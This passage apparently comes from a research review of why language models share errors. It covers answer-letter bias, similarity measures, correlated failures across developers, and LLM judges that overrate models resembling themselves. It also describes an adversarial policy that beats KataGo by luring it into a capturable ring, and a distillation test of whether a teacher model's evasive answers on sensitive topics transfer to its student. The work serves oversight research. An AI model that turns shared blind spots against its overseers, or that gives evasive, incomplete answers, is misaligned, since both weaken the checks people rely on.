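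Some agreement between models may not concern the content of the questions. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in which questions 24 models got right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters. It depended mostly on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, so it can't explain the agreement among hundreds of models. But it shows why researchers should shuffle the options.

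Tieman and Markou, who correct for tempting answers, also tested whether the similarity of two models' writing predicts how often they fail together. They compressed the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts with ordinary file-compression software. Two answers with patterns in common take up less space compressed together than compressed separately. To control for answers merely using the same characters, they repeated the test with the characters shuffled.

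Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Agreement beyond the expected level, on a scale with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar, so even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected. Similarity of meaning alone predicted almost nothing. The measure doesn't show why two models write alike, because a common base, common training text and distillation could all leave the same patterns.

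### Why better models share more mistakes

The link between accuracy and shared errors appears in other work too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compared 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard with a measure that uses the probabilities they give to each option. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are two models' probabilities for option $o$, their observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average over all questions of

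$$\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

The similarity score is

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. For two models that are 90% accurate on four-option questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.813. If they actually agree 88% of the time, their similarity is about 0.36.

The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. To keep distillation and continued training from distorting the result, they compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks.

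Comparing only models from different developers excludes distillation within a company but not between companies. It also leaves in pairs such as Qwen and a DeepSeek model built on a Qwen base. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which may be because developers increasingly train on other models' answers. It could also be because they use the same public instruction data or simply train for similar goals.

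The test questions may also explain the similarity. As models improve, they stop making haphazard mistakes, and the errors that remain may be mostly on questions with one very plausible wrong answer. The formula's expected agreement doesn't correct for this, because it assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the options. The researchers found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which counts against difficulty as the main cause. This doesn't rule out the effect of plausible wrong answers, though, because a question can be hard without having one that stands out.

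Shared mistakes make models less useful for checking each other. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging others overrated less accurate models, because it marked their errors as correct whenever it would have made the same ones. In *Great Models Think Alike*, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. Judges favoured similar models even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

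### Newer models

More recent models also share many errors across developers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, and measured how strongly their errors on the same questions were correlated. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. A shared family therefore added little to the correlation, although only nine of the 105 pairs were in the same family. Some of the correlation must come from the questions themselves, since many models get hard questions wrong.

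Chen also expanded the test to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs predicted that this would happen on only 2.3%. Pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group fails together. For example, three models might each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, but all three could fail together on a quarter of questions or on none. The joint failure rate matters more than the pairwise figures to someone hoping that a second or third model will catch the first one's mistakes.

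But a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong, and a fault in the automatic grading could do the same. Chen replaced an early grader that had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. With only 17 such problems, a few with wrong answer keys or faulty grading would explain much of the excess.

Results can also differ sharply by task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions and found that Claude's errors had a correlation of 0.74 with Gemini's and 0.82 with GPT-4o's. Some correlation is inevitable because all forecasters' errors depend on the same outcomes, but the paper cites a typical range of only 0.1–0.3 for people. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. With 62 tasks, the margin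 of error on 0.12 is about ±0.25, too small to explain the difference from 0.74. Claude and Gemini were the two best models in the 62-task test, so their low correlation is an exception to the rule that better models share more errors.

### A losing pattern in Go

Go programs provide a clearer case, because their developers have published much more about how they train them. KataGo, a strong open-source program, learns by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually fails to predict the capture until just before it happens. The adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at a setting that the researchers consider much stronger than the best human players, although human amateurs can beat the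 adversary.

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other very strong programs. These rates understate how widely the programs share the weakness, because the adversary plans its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and other programs reply differently. People can adapt as they play, and one of the researchers learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero. Other players have used it to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

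The programs did not need to share games to acquire this weakness. FAIR, Facebook's AI research group, trained ELF OpenGo on 20 million games that the program played against itself, and KataGo also generates its own games. But if programs seldom form large rings of stones when they play themselves, their separate collections of games will all contain few examples, and each program will learn little about such rings.

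Another possible cause was the convolutional network, which most of these programs probably use. It processes the board in small neighbourhoods, so it might judge whether stones are safe by a local rule that fails on a large ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a vision Transformer instead, using only games it played against itself. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it. After further training against the new program, the adversary won 78%, even when the program searched much more deeply.

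Only the 2.5% measures transfer, because the adversary that scored 78% had been retrained against its target. But the 78% shows that the new program had the weakness too, so convolutional networks can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the likely cause is either self-play training in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero or deep learning in general. They suggest that a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake.

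This is the best evidence from released systems that a shared method can produce a shared failure without shared weights, games or outputs. It does not isolate self-play as the cause, because Tseng and colleagues kept most of KataGo's training recipe. A program trained against a varied population of opponents, or on human games, would be a better test of whether self-play is responsible.

Close links between models didn't guarantee transfer either. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on an early version of KataGo worked poorly on later versions from the same training run. The developers have since added ring positions to KataGo's training, which stopped the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new one that won 56% of games against a version from May 2024. In August 2026, the KataGo project began moving its main training run to Transformers. Judging by Tseng and colleagues'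 experiment, that change alone is unlikely to remove the weakness.

### A student that did not copy its teacher's evasions

Comparing a distilled model with its teacher shows more directly whether an unwanted behaviour has transferred. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety* describes a comparison that the company CTGT made in July 2026. The teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, tends to give evasive or incomplete answers on certain sensitive topics. The student was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model whose reasoning about finance CTGT wanted to improve.

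When the student got a finance problem wrong, CTGT found the first faulty step and inserted a short hint there. The student then continued from the hint, and CTGT trained it on roughly the next 100 tokens. DeepSeek wrote the hints for one version of the student, while a second version wrote its own and so serves as a good control.

CTGT measured evasion with 304 prompts, pairing each sensitive question with a similar but harmless one. Automated judges scored how fully each answer dealt with the relevant facts. The table shows how much more evasive each model was on the sensitive questions, on a 100-point scale.

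| Model | Extra evasion on sensitive questions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with its own hints | 0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with DeepSeek's hints | −1.4 |

The student taught by DeepSeek was no more evasive than the control, so there was no sign of excess transfer. But the behaviour had very little chance of transferring in this experiment. DeepSeek contributed only short hints, and the training data consisted of a few hundred examples unrelated to the sensitive topics. The teacher and student also came from different developers. Transfer was usually weak under such conditions in the experiments on planted traits, and Askin and colleagues found that a student's misalignment depended mainly on which model supplied the probabilities. Here, the two versions were meant to differ only in who wrote the hints.

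The result is therefore useful to someone planning a similarly narrow form of distillation, but it provides little evidence about students trained on hundreds of thousands of complete answers from their teacher, as the small R1 models were. The study also did not test whether safety training or refusals passed from teacher to student. CTGT had an interest in the outcome because it was testing its own training method on a benchmark it had built.

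### What observation cannot separate

Models from the same developer are usually linked in several other ways. They may have the same base, data, safety training and teacher, so the 6.6 points that Kim and colleagues attribute to a shared developer could come from any of these. Adding more models to the regression would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't separate the effects of these links. The same problem affects the suspicion that jailbreaks developed on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT.

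Undisclosed links cause the opposite error. Suppose that linked models share 60% of their failures and unlinked models share 40%, a difference of 20 points. If 30% of the pairs that researchers believe to be unlinked are in fact linked, the supposedly unlinked pairs will share 46% of their failures, and the measured difference will shrink to 14 points. A finding that models from different developers fail together almost as often as models from one developer could therefore mean either that company links hardly matter or that many of the companies' models are linked.

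Over the past few years, models have become more accurate, developers have trained them more on other models' outputs, and more machine-written text has appeared on the web, where it can enter anyone's training data. All three changes could increase shared errors, and their effects are hard to separate because they happened together. Researchers could separate them by training models of equal accuracy with and without another model's outputs, but for commercial models only the developers have the records and computing power to do this.
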